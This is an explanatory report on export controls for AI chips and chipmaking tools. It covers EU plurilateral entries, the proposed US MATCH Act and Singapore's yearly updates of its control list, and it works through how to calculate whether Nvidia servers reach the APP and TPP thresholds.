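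The regulation's second example is wrong. According to the European Commission, 300 trillion operations at 16 bits also reach the threshold, but 300 × 16 is 4,800. The correct number is 375, since 375 × 16 is 6,000. The American threshold is 4,800, so the drafters probably adapted an American text and forgot to change this figure.

Nvidia's A100, a processor that Washington has restricted for China since 2022, scores 4,992. That is above 4,800 but below 6,000, so the EU's chip entry of November 2025 did not cover it. The 2026 regulation added a second test for chips that score at least 1,600 but less than 6,000. According to the National Law Review, such a chip is listed if it is designed for data centres and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the relevant silicon in square millimetres. The A100's silicon measures 826 square millimetres,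 which gives a density of about 6.04, so the EU list now covers it, four years after the American restriction.

Which machines the lithography entry covers also depends on the value chosen for a constant, K. Regulators estimate the finest detail a machine can print by multiplying the wavelength of its light by K and dividing by the numerical aperture, a property of the lens. The older Wassenaar entry sets K at 0.35 and covers machines that can print details of 45 nanometres or less. ASML's immersion machines use light of 193 nanometres and have a numerical aperture of 1.35, so the result is about 50 nanometres and the entry does not cover them. The EU's new entry sets K at 0.25, which lowers the result for the same machines to about 36 nanometres.

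But the new entry also requires that the machine can align one layer of a chip with the layer below to within 1.50 nanometres. This leaves out the two older ASML models that the Dutch added to their own list in September 2024. The EU-wide entry would not stop a chipmaker in Ireland from selling a used NXT:1980i to China, for example. Ireland would have to use Article 10 to apply the Dutch entry.

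EU sanctions ban sales to Russia of everything in Annex I, with some exceptions, so each item the EU adds to the annex by this method automatically falls under the ban the same day.

The EU's version of the American exception for friendlier destinations is a standing authorisation called EU001. It lets exporters send most listed items to nine countries without an individual licence: Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the National Law Review, all the EU-only entries qualify. Singapore, Taiwan and South Korea are not among the nine, although the last two have some of the world's most important chip factories.

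### How well the national controls match

The table compares the main controls that states have adopted outside the Wassenaar consensus. The American row covers only the September 2024 rule, because the United States had already imposed separate controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools for China.

| Jurisdiction | In force | Main items covered |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | July 2023 | 23 types of chipmaking equipment |
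| Netherlands | September 2023; extended September 2024 and April 2025 | Immersion lithography and deposition; later, more inspection equipment |
| United Kingdom | April 2024; extended December 2025 | Quantum and semiconductor technology, metal 3D printers; later, changes to match the EU list |
| Canada | July 2024 | Quantum computers and some semiconductor technology |
| United States | September 2024 | Quantum computers, some chipmaking tools, gate-all-around know-how, metal 3D printers |
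| European Union | November 2025; extended November 2026 | Most of the items above, plus high-performance chips |

The first EU-wide equipment controls came more than two years after Japan's. European states outside the EU can take longer still. Norway copies the EU's control list, Annex I, into its own regulations, and a Mondaq article, *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies*, predicted that it would adopt the 2026 update only after the update had entered into force in the EU.

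### Whether the method works better than consensus

Supporters of plurilateral controls can point to their speed. The EU regulation of 2025 included both changes agreed by consensus and changes agreed without it. The decisions of the 2024 Wassenaar Plenary, set out in a list dated 5 December 2024, took more than eleven months to reach EU exporters, while the extra commitments of 23 May 2025 took less than six. The American rule applied as soon as the government published it.

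This comparison makes the method look somewhat faster than it was, because it counts the EU's time only from when 27 governments had agreed. By then, some of the items had been under Dutch or Japanese control for almost two years. The procedure removes Russia's veto, but the EU still relied on all its members accepting the package, so a single reluctant government could presumably have held it up.

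Whether such delays matter depends on who makes the product. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands can together control most of the supply of advanced chipmaking equipment, and a Chinese factory that cannot buy from their companies has few good alternatives. Finished AI processors are much harder for a small group to control, because they come mostly from Taiwan and traders can resell them from almost anywhere. The EU's chip entries therefore mainly restrict servers that pass through Europe.

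Differences between states' rules also create work for exporters who try to comply. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *EU updates dual-use control list*, advises companies to check both EU and national requirements. A multinational that makes the same tool in three countries may need three classifications, and an engineer who sends a design file between its offices may need a licence in one direction but not the other.

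The complaint about legitimacy is more serious, though it is easy to overstate. Like Wassenaar entries, the EU and American entries describe products and do not name China as a target. The exemptions account for most of the difference in how countries are treated. A Norwegian company can receive a listed server from Germany under EU001, while a sale to a Singaporean or Chinese company needs a licence. The German authorities may well approve the Singaporean sale and refuse the Chinese one.

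Countries outside the group also had no say in the text. Singapore, whose control list follows the EU's, faces entries that 27 other governments agreed among themselves, although it had no vote in Wassenaar either. The EU list is useful to such countries because it puts many of the scattered national controls into one public document that they can copy.

Smaller groups are weaker at sharing information. Wassenaar members have to report refused sales only for items on the Wassenaar lists. If Japan refuses to license a tool that appears only on its national list, the arrangement does not require it to warn the Netherlands, and the buyer can try there next. Allies can exchange such warnings privately, but that depends on good relations, and relations have recently worsened.

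### The MATCH Act

The United States is considering a law on chipmaking equipment for China that would set its allies a deadline. Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in Congress in April 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the bill's two main parts as introduced were a ban on selling certain machines anywhere in China and much tighter licensing for all facilities belonging to five Chinese companies, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. An early amendment dropped one type of etching machine from the countrywide ban but kept immersion lithography in it.

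The bill would give American officials 60 days to identify the equipment and facilities covered. The Department of Commerce would have 150 days to persuade supplier countries, mainly Japan and the Netherlands, to adopt equivalent controls. If they did not, the United States would extend its foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to some goods made abroad with American technology. ASML would then need American permission even for sales that Dutch law allowed. The House and Senate versions differed on details, including the deadline and the conditions for a waiver.

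Supporters argue that voluntary alignment has left large gaps. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), summarising the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, reports that Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. They can use this older equipment to make advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend AI processors, by exposing each wafer several times. The bill's sponsors also want to stop Chinese companies from ordering equipment for an old factory and moving it to a more advanced one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026).

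European governments object to the US imposing chip controls on its allies, even where they share its concern. *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the bill went "way too far". He said that if Congress adopted it, the Netherlands would ask the US administration not to enforce it. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers four days later. *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), by China's state news agency, Xinhua, cites a POLITICO report of the meeting and quotes the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič: "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed."

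Šefčovič also said that European controls were effective and that there was no leakage. This does not really answer the Americans' main complaint, which is about what the Dutch and Japanese rules permit. ASML's engineers can legally service machines in advanced Chinese factories, so even perfect enforcement of Dutch law would not stop them.

The bill also faces practical objections. IO+ reports critics' fears that Chinese companies cut off from maintenance would take the machines apart and copy them, and puts ASML's possible losses at up to $9 billion in Chinese sales. Under decrees China issued this year, a foreign company can face severe penalties for abandoning a contract to obey another country's sanctions, so ASML could break one government's law by obeying another's. From the American side, Amuse on X argues that pressure combined with negotiation already worked in 2024, and that a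 fixed test of equivalence would leave the president with less to offer.

Congress has softened one important provision of the MATCH Act, so that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines rather than face an outright ban. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the key lawmakers to approve adding the bill to the annual defence package (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress has passed that package every year for more than half a century, so the bill is likely to become law, but as of 5 December it had not. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" and planned to raise it with the Americans at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which cited Reuters (Chen, 2026,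 *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’*).

The threat may work, because the Netherlands has usually tightened its controls after American pressure and might prefer a Dutch rule it dislikes to an American one. But the plurilateral method depends on governments trusting one another to license exports on the group's behalf. If the United States overrides the Netherlands whenever it finds a Dutch decision too lenient, the Dutch have less reason to adopt the next control voluntarily.

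### Proposals for a new regime

Some specialists would replace these improvised arrangements with a permanent body. The most ambitious proposals are for a successor to CoCom, limited to the countries that make the most important technology. Its members could agree to deny AI chips to China in particular. A more modest proposal, "Wassenaar minus one", would include every Wassenaar member except Russia.

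A permanent body could give its members a single text, a common starting date and a regular exchange of information about refused sales, all of which the present method lacks. It would also need rules for settling disagreements between members, which would be hard to write. The Netherlands is unlikely to join a body in which the United States could block ASML's sales, as CoCom members could once block each other's. If the new body decided by consensus, however, the Netherlands could block the measures the United States wanted most.

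None of these proposals has led to a new regime, and the United States, the most obvious country to found one, has reduced its role in multilateral work.

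## How Singapore writes the international lists into its law

Singapore copies the international control lists into an order under its own export control law, and usually replaces that order every year. It takes military items from Wassenaar's munitions list and dual-use items from the EU list. Until November 2025, the EU list contained only items the four regimes had agreed to control, so copying it gave Singapore all their dual-use controls in one document. The EU then added AI chips, quantum computers and chipmaking tools that no regime has agreed to control. As of 5 December 2026, Singapore had not published an order showing whether it will copy these too.

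### Why a state outside the regimes copies their lists

Singapore's trade ministry announced an export control system in 2002, as part of international efforts against terrorism and the trafficking of weapons of mass destruction. Iswaran (2007), a minister of state there, gave this account to parliament in *2nd Reading by MOS Iswaran on Strategic Goods (Control) (Amendment) Bill*. He said the government had worried that a very strict system would take up traders' time and money and could drive legitimate trade elsewhere.

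Officials still describe the controls as protection for a trading hub. Singapore Customs, which runs the system, calls Singapore "a responsible trading nation" in its *Strategic Goods Control Overview* and says it needs safeguards against illicit shipments through its ports. *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2024), from the UN crime research institute UNICRI, describes Singapore as Southeast Asia's busiest transit and transhipment centre. The foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, has said the country's trade is three times its GDP.

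Singapore also needs other countries' technology. In February 2025 Tan See Leng, the second minister for trade and industry, told parliament that securing access to leading-edge technology was in the national interest, according to CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties to bypass US*. Supplier governments are probably more willing to license sales to a country that controls what leaves its ports, and they can judge its controls more easily if it uses a list they know.

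Legal obligation only partly explains why Singapore follows the international lists. Singapore Customs' *Amendments to Strategic Goods (Control) Order (SGCO)* (2025) presents the regular updates as part of an international obligation to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction. But Singapore's law came into force more than a year before the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, and the resolution does not require controls on most of the items on the list. Singapore Customs' *Updates to the Strategic Goods (Control) Order, Strategic Goods (Control) (Brokering) Order* (2025), a set of official answers for traders, more accurately describes Singapore as following the lists "in line with international practice". Singapore is therefore free to stop following the lists, or to follow only part of them.

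### The Act and the rules under it

The main law is the Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002 (SGCA), in force since 1 January 2003. It covers exports, transhipment, transit, electronic transfers of technology and brokering. Ministers set the detailed rules under the Act, and separate regulations implement UN sanctions.

| Instrument | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002 (SGCA) | The permit requirement, the offences and the minister's power to list items |
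| Strategic Goods (Control) Order (SGCO) | The military list and the dual-use list |
| Strategic Goods (Control) Regulations | Permit procedures, and separate lists for transhipment and transit |
| Strategic Goods (Control) (Brokering) Order 2019 | The goods for which brokers must register |
| Regulation of Imports and Exports Regulations | Trade bans, mostly to carry out UN sanctions |

Section 4A of the Act lets the minister list goods and technology by an order in the Gazette, the government's official journal. Singapore Statutes Online's *Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002* (2002) defines dual-use goods as any goods that can serve both a non-military purpose and either a military purpose or an activity connected with weapons of mass destruction. An AI processor easily meets this test. The definition does not mention the regimes or the EU, so the minister could list a processor that nobody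 else has listed, without a new Act of parliament.

Model weights would be harder to list. The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use goods, and it includes software, meaning one or more programs stored on a device. A chip blueprint clearly qualifies as technology. Weights are numbers that a program reads, and lawyers could dispute whether they are part of the program or necessary to use any goods.

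The SGCO contains the control list. In *Updates to Singapore's Strategic Trade Controls*, a presentation to exporters on behalf of Singapore Customs, Feroz (2025) counts 149 category codes in the list's two parts. Military codes begin with ML, and dual-use codes follow the EU's numbering, so an exporter who has classified a server as 4A003 in Germany can look for the same code in Singapore.

The *Strategic Goods (Control) (Brokering) Order 2019* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2019) is much narrower. It covers only ML1 to ML4 and ML8, which are mainly firearms, larger guns, ammunition, bombs, missiles and explosives, and it includes no dual-use items. Arranging for AI servers to go straight from Taiwan to Malaysia therefore does not, by itself, require a Singaporean middleman to register.

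Singapore carries out UN sanctions differently because they depend on the country as well as the item. Since 8 November 2017, it has banned all commercial trade in goods with North Korea, including goods that only pass through its ports. The WTO's *Singapore #5830 (v.3)* (2024), which records these bans as Singapore reported them, also cites the documents that contain the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists. The Security Council thus makes the group's lists binding on Singapore for North Korea, although Singapore is not a member of the group.

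Feroz also includes Russia among the countries covered by these regulations. The Security Council has not sanctioned Russia, which can veto its resolutions. Singapore imposed its own restrictions after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, so it has restricted trade at least once without a decision by the UN or an export control regime.

### The yearly update

Singapore reprints the EU list's entries in the schedule to the SGCO, so a change by the EU has no effect in Singapore until the minister issues a new order. The order itself can be very short. Singapore Statutes Online's *Strategic Goods (Control) Order 2021* (2021) declares everything in its schedule to be strategic goods or technology and revokes the previous year's order.

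The other rules cite the SGCO by its year and number, so the ministry has to amend them too. In the *Strategic Goods (Control) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (Government Gazette, 2025), the ministry replaced one such reference and corrected several outdated citations.

The table gives the dates of recent updates, taken mainly from two Singapore Customs circulars to traders, *Changes to the Strategic Goods Control List* (2024) and *Changes to the Strategic Goods Control Legislations* (2025), and from WorldECR's *Changes to Singapore Strategic Control List to come into effect in October* (2022).

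| Update | Published in the Gazette | In force | Wassenaar munitions and EU dual-use lists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | July 2022 | 1 October 2022 | 2021 |
| 2024 (SGCO 2024) | 1 August 2024 | 1 October 2024 | 2023 |
| 2025 (SGCO 2025) | 1 October 2025 | 1 December 2025 | 2024 |
| 2026 | Nothing by 5 December 2026 | – | 2025, if the pattern continues |

Singapore Customs says the two months between publication and entry into force give traders time to adjust. It also publishes the old and new wording side by side. Many of the 2025 changes make little practical difference. The definition of "biopolymers", for instance, moved from the general definitions to a note beside the entry that uses the word. Other changes extend the controls, including a new military entry for craft that carry people or cargo above the stratosphere without going into orbit. Singapore Customs warns that an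 update may invalidate its earlier advice on how to classify a product, so companies have to recheck even products that have not changed.

Singapore sometimes gets help from the regimes. In July 2017 Wassenaar's technical experts spoke to Singaporean companies at a seminar on that year's forthcoming order, according to Singapore Customs' *Courses and Events*. The programme included American and European views of the lists. Companies could question the experts, but only about entries that members had already agreed on.

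### How long a change takes to arrive

Singapore updates the two halves of its list at different speeds, because the military half comes directly from Wassenaar and the dual-use half comes through the EU. Two changes from the 2024 Wassenaar Plenary illustrate this difference: the military entry for sub-orbital craft, and a dual-use control on technology for producing metal alloy powders for 3D printing.

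| Step | Sub-orbital craft (military) | Metal powder technology (dual-use) |
|---|---|---|
| New Wassenaar list | 5 December 2024 | 5 December 2024 |
| In force on the EU dual-use list | Not needed | 15 November 2025 |
| Singapore publishes its order | 1 October 2025 | Not by 5 December 2026 |
| In force in Singapore | 1 December 2025 | – |
| Time since the Wassenaar list | 361 days | Two years so far |

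SGCO 2025 follows the 2024 EU list, so it came too early to include the change to metal powders. The EU took 345 days to apply that change, and 385 days later Singapore had still not issued a new order. If Singapore had published one on 5 December 2026 and allowed the usual two months before it took effect, the control would have started in February 2027, about 26 months after the agreement in Vienna.

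This delay is probably not unusual. The EU lists of 2025 and 2026 each included the regimes' decisions from the year before. If the 2024 list did the same, the newest Wassenaar changes in the dual-use half of SGCO 2025 dated from December 2023 and were about two years old when they took effect. The newest changes in the military half were about one year old.

A late update can leave Singapore's controls either too weak or too strict. The Australia Group recently tightened its control on machines that make DNA and RNA. According to the National Law Review, the EU list now covers machines that can make continuous chains longer than 500 bases, down from 1,500. A machine that can make chains of up to 1,000 bases therefore needs a licence to leave the EU, but probably does not need a permit to leave Singapore unless the exporter has reason to suspect a weapons use. The EU has also loosened its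 control on rechargeable cells, raising the threshold from 350 to 500 watt-hours per kilogram. A German company can therefore export a cell that stores 400 watt-hours per kilogram without a licence, while its Singaporean competitor probably still needs a permit.

Singapore could shorten the wait by copying Wassenaar's dual-use list directly, as it already does with the munitions list. Its drafters would then have to combine that list with those of the other three regimes, which the EU currently does for them.

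### The EU entries that no regime has agreed

Singapore Customs describes the EU list as an amalgamation of the items that the four regimes control. That was a fair description of the 2024 list, but it stopped being accurate on 15 November 2025, when the EU's new 500-series entries took effect. SGCO 2025 had been published six weeks before that date and was due to come into force on 1 December.

The new entries are not in SGCO 2025. Feroz's summary of the codes that the order changed lists none in the 500 series and none in Category 4, which covers computers. The problem will arise with the next order if Singapore follows the 2025 EU list, as its past practice suggests it will. That list includes 3A501, for chips with very high computing performance, and 4A507, for computers that contain them.

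The minister clearly has the legal power to adopt these entries, but doing so is politically difficult because Singapore has long distinguished between controls with multilateral backing and controls that one country imposes alone. Tan told parliament in 2025 that the SGCA is aligned with the multilateral regimes, whereas American controls on advanced chips are unilateral and fall outside them. On 24 November 2026 the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, repeated that "We do not enforce America's export controls", according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. The EU entries fit neither category well, because twenty-seven governments accepted them but no multilateral regime adopted them.

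If Singapore copied the entries, it would require its own permits and its own officials would decide whom to refuse, so it would not be enforcing American law. The entries also apply to every destination, which suits a government that wants, in Balakrishnan's words, "to say the same thing in Beijing and Washington". China might still see the change as a concession to the United States, especially since the EU chip entry uses the American measure of performance.

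The effect on Singapore's own chip factories would probably be small. Tan said they concentrate on mature chips for appliances, cars and industrial equipment, which perform far below the level that the EU entry covers. Companies that send AI servers abroad would have to do most of the extra work. Some would no doubt complain that competitors elsewhere faced no such requirement, the danger to trade that Iswaran described in 2007.

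The entries would also miss much of the business that has drawn attention to Singapore. About 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in one recent quarter was billed there, but according to Tan, physical deliveries to Singapore made up less than 1 per cent of its revenue, and customers mainly used those products there. An export control does not cover servers that a Singaporean company buys in one foreign country and has delivered to another. To cover those sales, the minister would probably have to add the same codes to the Brokering Order, which currently has no dual-use codes.

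Leaving out the 500 series would keep Singapore's list in line with the regimes and its official position intact. Drafters could easily find the entries by number and delete them, but every year they would also have to check for ordinary entries that refer to them. In the 2025 EU list, for example, the general entry for computer technology also covered the technology for quantum computers. Singapore would also lack its own list-based control on chips that the EU, a major trading partner, considers sensitive enough to license. European officials might consider that when they assess a sale to a Singaporean buyer.

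Norway seems likely to accept the EU's additions as a package, judging by the forecast on Mondaq. But Norway belongs to the regimes and takes part in the discussions in Vienna, so it can more easily present the entries as partly its own work, whereas Singapore would be adopting commitments that other governments made without it.

No published document shows which course Singapore will take on the EU entries. Singapore Customs still gives SGCO 2025 as the current list. It scheduled an 8 September 2026 seminar with American and Japanese officials that includes regulatory updates. Ministers may still be deciding, or the delay may be routine, since the 2025 order also came out two months later in the year than the 2024 one.

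Even if Singapore copied the whole 2025 EU list, its order would leave out Nvidia's A100 and similar chips, which the EU added in November 2026. On Singapore's usual timetable, that addition would not take effect there until late 2027.

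## Checking whether an AI server is on the list

An exporter checks whether a server needs a permit by comparing its technical specifications with the control list. This can give odd results for AI hardware. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 processors, announced in 2022, exceeds the speed threshold that Wassenaar members have agreed and Singapore copies. A server with eight of the newer B300 processors falls far below that threshold, although it is much faster at AI work. The EU and the United States control both servers because their lists also use a measure designed for AI.

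### How to read an entry

Singapore has no separate test for AI products. Singapore Customs' *Joint Advisory* (2025), a circular to traders on AI chips, repeats that goods are controlled if they meet the technical specifications in Singapore's control list, the SGCO.

Under Singapore Customs' *Guidebook on the Determination of Strategic Goods*, the exporter first works out what the product does and whether it was specially designed or modified for military use. Commercial green paint probably doesn't count as a military modification, but green paint that reflects infrared probably does. The exporter checks an ordinary AI server against the dual-use list.

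The exporter then looks for possible codes. In the code 4A003, the 4 stands for computers, the A for equipment (D would mean software and E technology), and the first 0 for the Wassenaar Arrangement. A 1 there would mean the missile regime, and a 2 would mean the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The guidebook does not define a 5, which the EU uses for items it adds outside the regimes.

The next step is to compare the product with the wording of each entry. Terms in double quotation marks have a definition that applies throughout that part of the list, while a technical note beside the entry defines terms in single quotation marks. Other notes can exclude a product that meets every numerical threshold in the entry. The guidebook gives the example of a piece of steel that measures 50 by 30 by 10 millimetres and is usable in a long-range rocket. It can withstand 2,350 megapascals, well above the threshold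 of 1,950 in entry 1C216, but it is not listed because a note excludes pieces with no side longer than 75 millimetres.

The buyer's plans do not affect a product's control-list code, but even an unlisted product can need a permit if there is a suspected link to weapons of mass destruction.

### The entries that could cover AI hardware

| Entry | What it covers | Does it cover an ordinary AI server? |
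|---|---|---|
| 3A001 | Chips with special properties, such as resistance to radiation | Unlikely |
| 4A003 | Computers and assemblies above a limit for 64-bit speed | Depends on the processors |
| 4A004 | Neural, systolic array and optical computers | Unlikely |
| 5A002 | Products that use strong encryption | Possibly |
| 3A501 and 4A507 (EU; not in SGCO 2025) | Chips with very high computing performance, and computers containing them | Yes, with current data-centre chips |

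Entry 3A001, where one would expect to find AI processors, has no general speed limit for ordinary silicon processors. It covers properties such as operation at extreme temperatures and the use of unusual semiconductor materials. Entry 3E002 covers technology for developing or producing certain processor cores, including those that can perform more than eight 16-bit multiply-and-add steps per cycle. An engineer in Singapore may therefore need a permit to email the design of an AI processor core abroad, even though shipping the finished chip does not require one.

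Under the definition in the European Commission's 2025 list, a neural computer in 4A004 must have hardware that can change the weights and number of connections between its components based on earlier data. An Nvidia processor stores a network's weights as numbers in memory and its circuits stay the same, so running a neural network does not make it a neural computer in this sense. Google's AI chips use a design called a systolic array, but the entry on systolic array computers probably excludes them too, because it requires that the user be able to control the flow of data at the level of individual logic gates.

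Encryption is easier to overlook than speed, but a server could need a permit because of its encryption alone. A general note at the start of the list requires exporters to check encryption functions against the information security entries, even when they are only part of another product. Entry 5A002 includes computers, and its basic threshold for common types of encryption is a key longer than 56 bits, while modern encryption normally uses at least 128. Many products are excluded because they are sold freely to the public, but a large AI server that the maker configures for one customer may not qualify for this exclusion.

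A computer inside other equipment can also take that equipment's control status. If a hospital scanner needs a fast computer to work, and the computer is not its principal element, the exporter classifies the scanner instead of the computer. This exception is unlikely to help a company that puts an AI server in a larger cabinet with fans and cables, because the server is plainly the principal element.

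### Calculating adjusted peak performance

Entry 4A003 measures computer performance by adjusted peak performance (APP). Wassenaar members agreed on this measure in December 2005 to replace a formula used for more than a decade, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). APP is expressed in weighted teraflops (WT). A teraflop is a trillion arithmetic operations per second on numbers with a fractional part.

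The formula is:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is the maximum speed of each processor in teraflops, counting only additions and multiplications on numbers at least 64 bits long. W is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. Vector processors apply one instruction to a long row of numbers. The drafters gave them the higher weight because they came closer to their theoretical speed on the programs that mattered to the drafters. A processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic has an R of zero, so AI chips of this kind add nothing to a server's calculated performance, however many it contains.

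The EU's 2025 list covers computers with an APP above 70 WT, and the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department lists the same figure. Singapore's limit should also be 70 WT, because SGCO 2024 followed the 2023 EU list and Singapore Customs recorded no changes to the computer entries in SGCO 2025. An earlier version of the international entry set the limit at 29 WT.

The right weight is less obvious for AI processors. To count as a vector processor, a chip needs at least two vector units and at least eight registers that each hold 64 or more numbers. Nvidia's processors work on numbers in groups of 32, so the right weight is probably 0.3. The calculations below use both weights.

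Nvidia's data sheet for the H100, in the version made for eight-processor boards, lists a 64-bit speed of 34 teraflops, or 67 with the chip's special circuits for multiplying matrices. The rules require the highest speed theoretically possible, which is 67, so eight processors have 536 teraflops. Multiplying that by 0.3 gives about 161 WT, more than twice the limit. Using the slower speed of 34 would give about 82 WT, which is still over the limit.

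For newer chips, Nvidia publishes figures for complete boards with eight processors. The Rubin figures are preliminary.

| Eight-processor board | 64-bit speed (teraflops) | APP with weight 0.3 | APP with weight 0.9 | Above 70 WT? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 536 | 161 | 482 | Yes |
| B200 | 296 | 89 | 266 | Yes |
| B300 | 10 | 3 | 9 | No |
| Rubin | 265 | 80 | 239 | Yes |

The B300 server falls well short of the threshold. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* gives a slightly higher 64-bit speed of 1.39 teraflops per chip, but even at that speed and with the higher weight, eight chips reach only about 10 WT. The server's ordinary processors add too little to bring it up to the threshold.

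### When processors count as one computer

A single H100 reaches at most about 60 WT, so the H100 server is listed only because exporters must add up the performance of its processors. They do this when the processors operate simultaneously, share memory and were specially designed to be combined. Processors share memory when each can reach any memory location in the system through hardware alone. Nvidia's NVLink connections appear to meet this test, because they let each processor on the board read the others' memory directly.

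The rules exclude processors connected by a local network or by shared input/output connections from a computer's combined performance total. A data centre with a thousand H100 servers on an ordinary network therefore counts as a thousand computers of 161 WT each. An exporter whose server contains eight H100 cards without NVLink might also argue that the cards count separately, which would put each card below the limit.

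Nvidia also sells the B300 in a rack of 72 processors connected by NVLink. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood lists this version's 64-bit speed as 1.3 teraflops. The 72 chips therefore total about 94 teraflops, which is 28 WT with the lower weight and 84 WT with the higher one. The rack's 36 ordinary processors would add to either figure. The answer for the eight-processor server may therefore not apply to a whole rack.

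If the board leaves the country without the rest of the server, the relevant paragraph is 4A003.c, which covers assemblies designed to combine processors beyond the same limit. Another paragraph covers equipment that connects computers externally at more than 2 gigabytes per second per link so that they perform as one. It excludes ordinary network cards, but some specialised connecting equipment could be listed even when the servers it connects are not.

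### The American measures

The United States has its own entry for AI chips, 3A090. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised it in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023. The entry was still in use in April 2026, according to a BIS notice (2026).

The entry uses total processing performance (TPP), which the EU later adopted with a higher threshold. An exporter can usually calculate TPP by multiplying the speed on the data sheet by the bit length of the numbers involved. If a chip works with several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

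Under the 2023 revision, paragraph 3A090.a covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density is 5.92 or more. Paragraph 3A090.b covers two groups of less powerful chips:

- a TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800, with a density from 1.6 to just under 5.92
- a TPP of at least 1,600, with a density from 3.2 to just under 5.92

Chips below 4,800 are outside the entry if they are neither designed nor marketed for data centres.

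Performance density is TPP per square millimetre, but not all the silicon in a package counts towards the area. Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, uses the same measure. Its *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller* includes only logic silicon made with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the chip, so the stacks of memory beside the processor don't count. The density test makes it harder to avoid the control by replacing one large chip with several small ones.

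The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Its silicon measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 19. The eight B300 chips on Nvidia's board together perform 108,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, or 13,500 trillion each, so each chip has a TPP of 13,500 × 4 = 54,000. Each B300 contains two pieces of silicon, both close to the maximum of about 858 square millimetres that lithography machines can print, so its density is at least 31.

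| Processor | Speed used (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Multiple of the 4,800 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 3.3 |
| B200 | 4,500 at 8 bits | 36,000 | 7.5 |
| B300 | 13,500 at 4 bits | 54,000 | 11.3 |
| Rubin | 35,000 at 4 bits | 140,000 | 29.2 |

TPP applies to each chip, so the exporter does not add up the TPP of the eight processors on a board. A separate entry, 4A090, covers computers that contain a listed chip. The EU's 4A507 works the same way. Both the H100 and the B300 easily exceed the EU's main threshold of 6,000.

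Chip designers can aim just below a published limit. Nvidia's H20, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under 2,400, and a density of about 2.9, just under 3.2. (American officials imposed a licence requirement on it separately in 2025.)

### Why the two measures disagree

A single B300 chip has more than three times the TPP of an H100, but its 64-bit speed is about 98 per cent lower. The two measures depend on different circuits. Scientists who simulate the weather or a nuclear explosion want long, precise numbers because they repeat calculations millions of times, and small rounding errors can build up until the result is useless. A neural network can tolerate much rougher arithmetic, because its answer depends on the combined effect of a huge number of weights.

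Higher-precision circuits also take up more space on the chip. The area of a multiplier circuit grows roughly with the square of the length of the numbers it multiplies, so removing a 64-bit unit makes room for many 4-bit ones. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia cut the 64-bit speed of each chip from 40 teraflops in the B200 to 1.39 in the B300 and raised its 4-bit speed by half. Lockwood regards the B300 as optimised for inference, which means running trained models. Nvidia had good commercial reasons for this design, and the design did not help it avoid the American controls, so the low APP is probably a side effect.

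Wassenaar members could not fix the problem by lowering the APP limit, because a limit low enough to cover the B300 server, below 3 WT, would also cover ordinary computers. A server processor with 192 cores that each perform 32 operations per cycle at 2.25 gigahertz reaches 13.8 teraflops, or about 4 WT, without any AI chip. Companies worldwide use such processors to run websites and databases.

APP is becoming a less reliable measure even of scientific computing. Nvidia lists the Rubin board at 265 teraflops for ordinary 64-bit calculations, but at 1,600 teraflops for emulated 64-bit matrix multiplication. Emulation splits the calculation into less precise pieces that the circuits for AI work can handle. The APP rules count only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits, so they probably exclude the higher figure. A future chip with almost no 64-bit circuits could then be useful for weapons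 simulations and still have a low APP.

A company in Singapore needs a permit under 4A003 to export the H100 server. 4A003 does not cover the B300 server, and SGCO 2025 has no entry based on TPP that would. Exporting the B300 server therefore needs a permit only if another rule applies, such as the encryption entry or the rule on weapons of mass destruction, although American law may separately require a licence.

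### Mistakes that change the answer

A trader who classifies one H100 finds it below the APP limit and may wrongly conclude that the server is unlisted too. The opposite mistake is to add up the TPP of all the chips on a board, which could make a server with several modest processors look listed.

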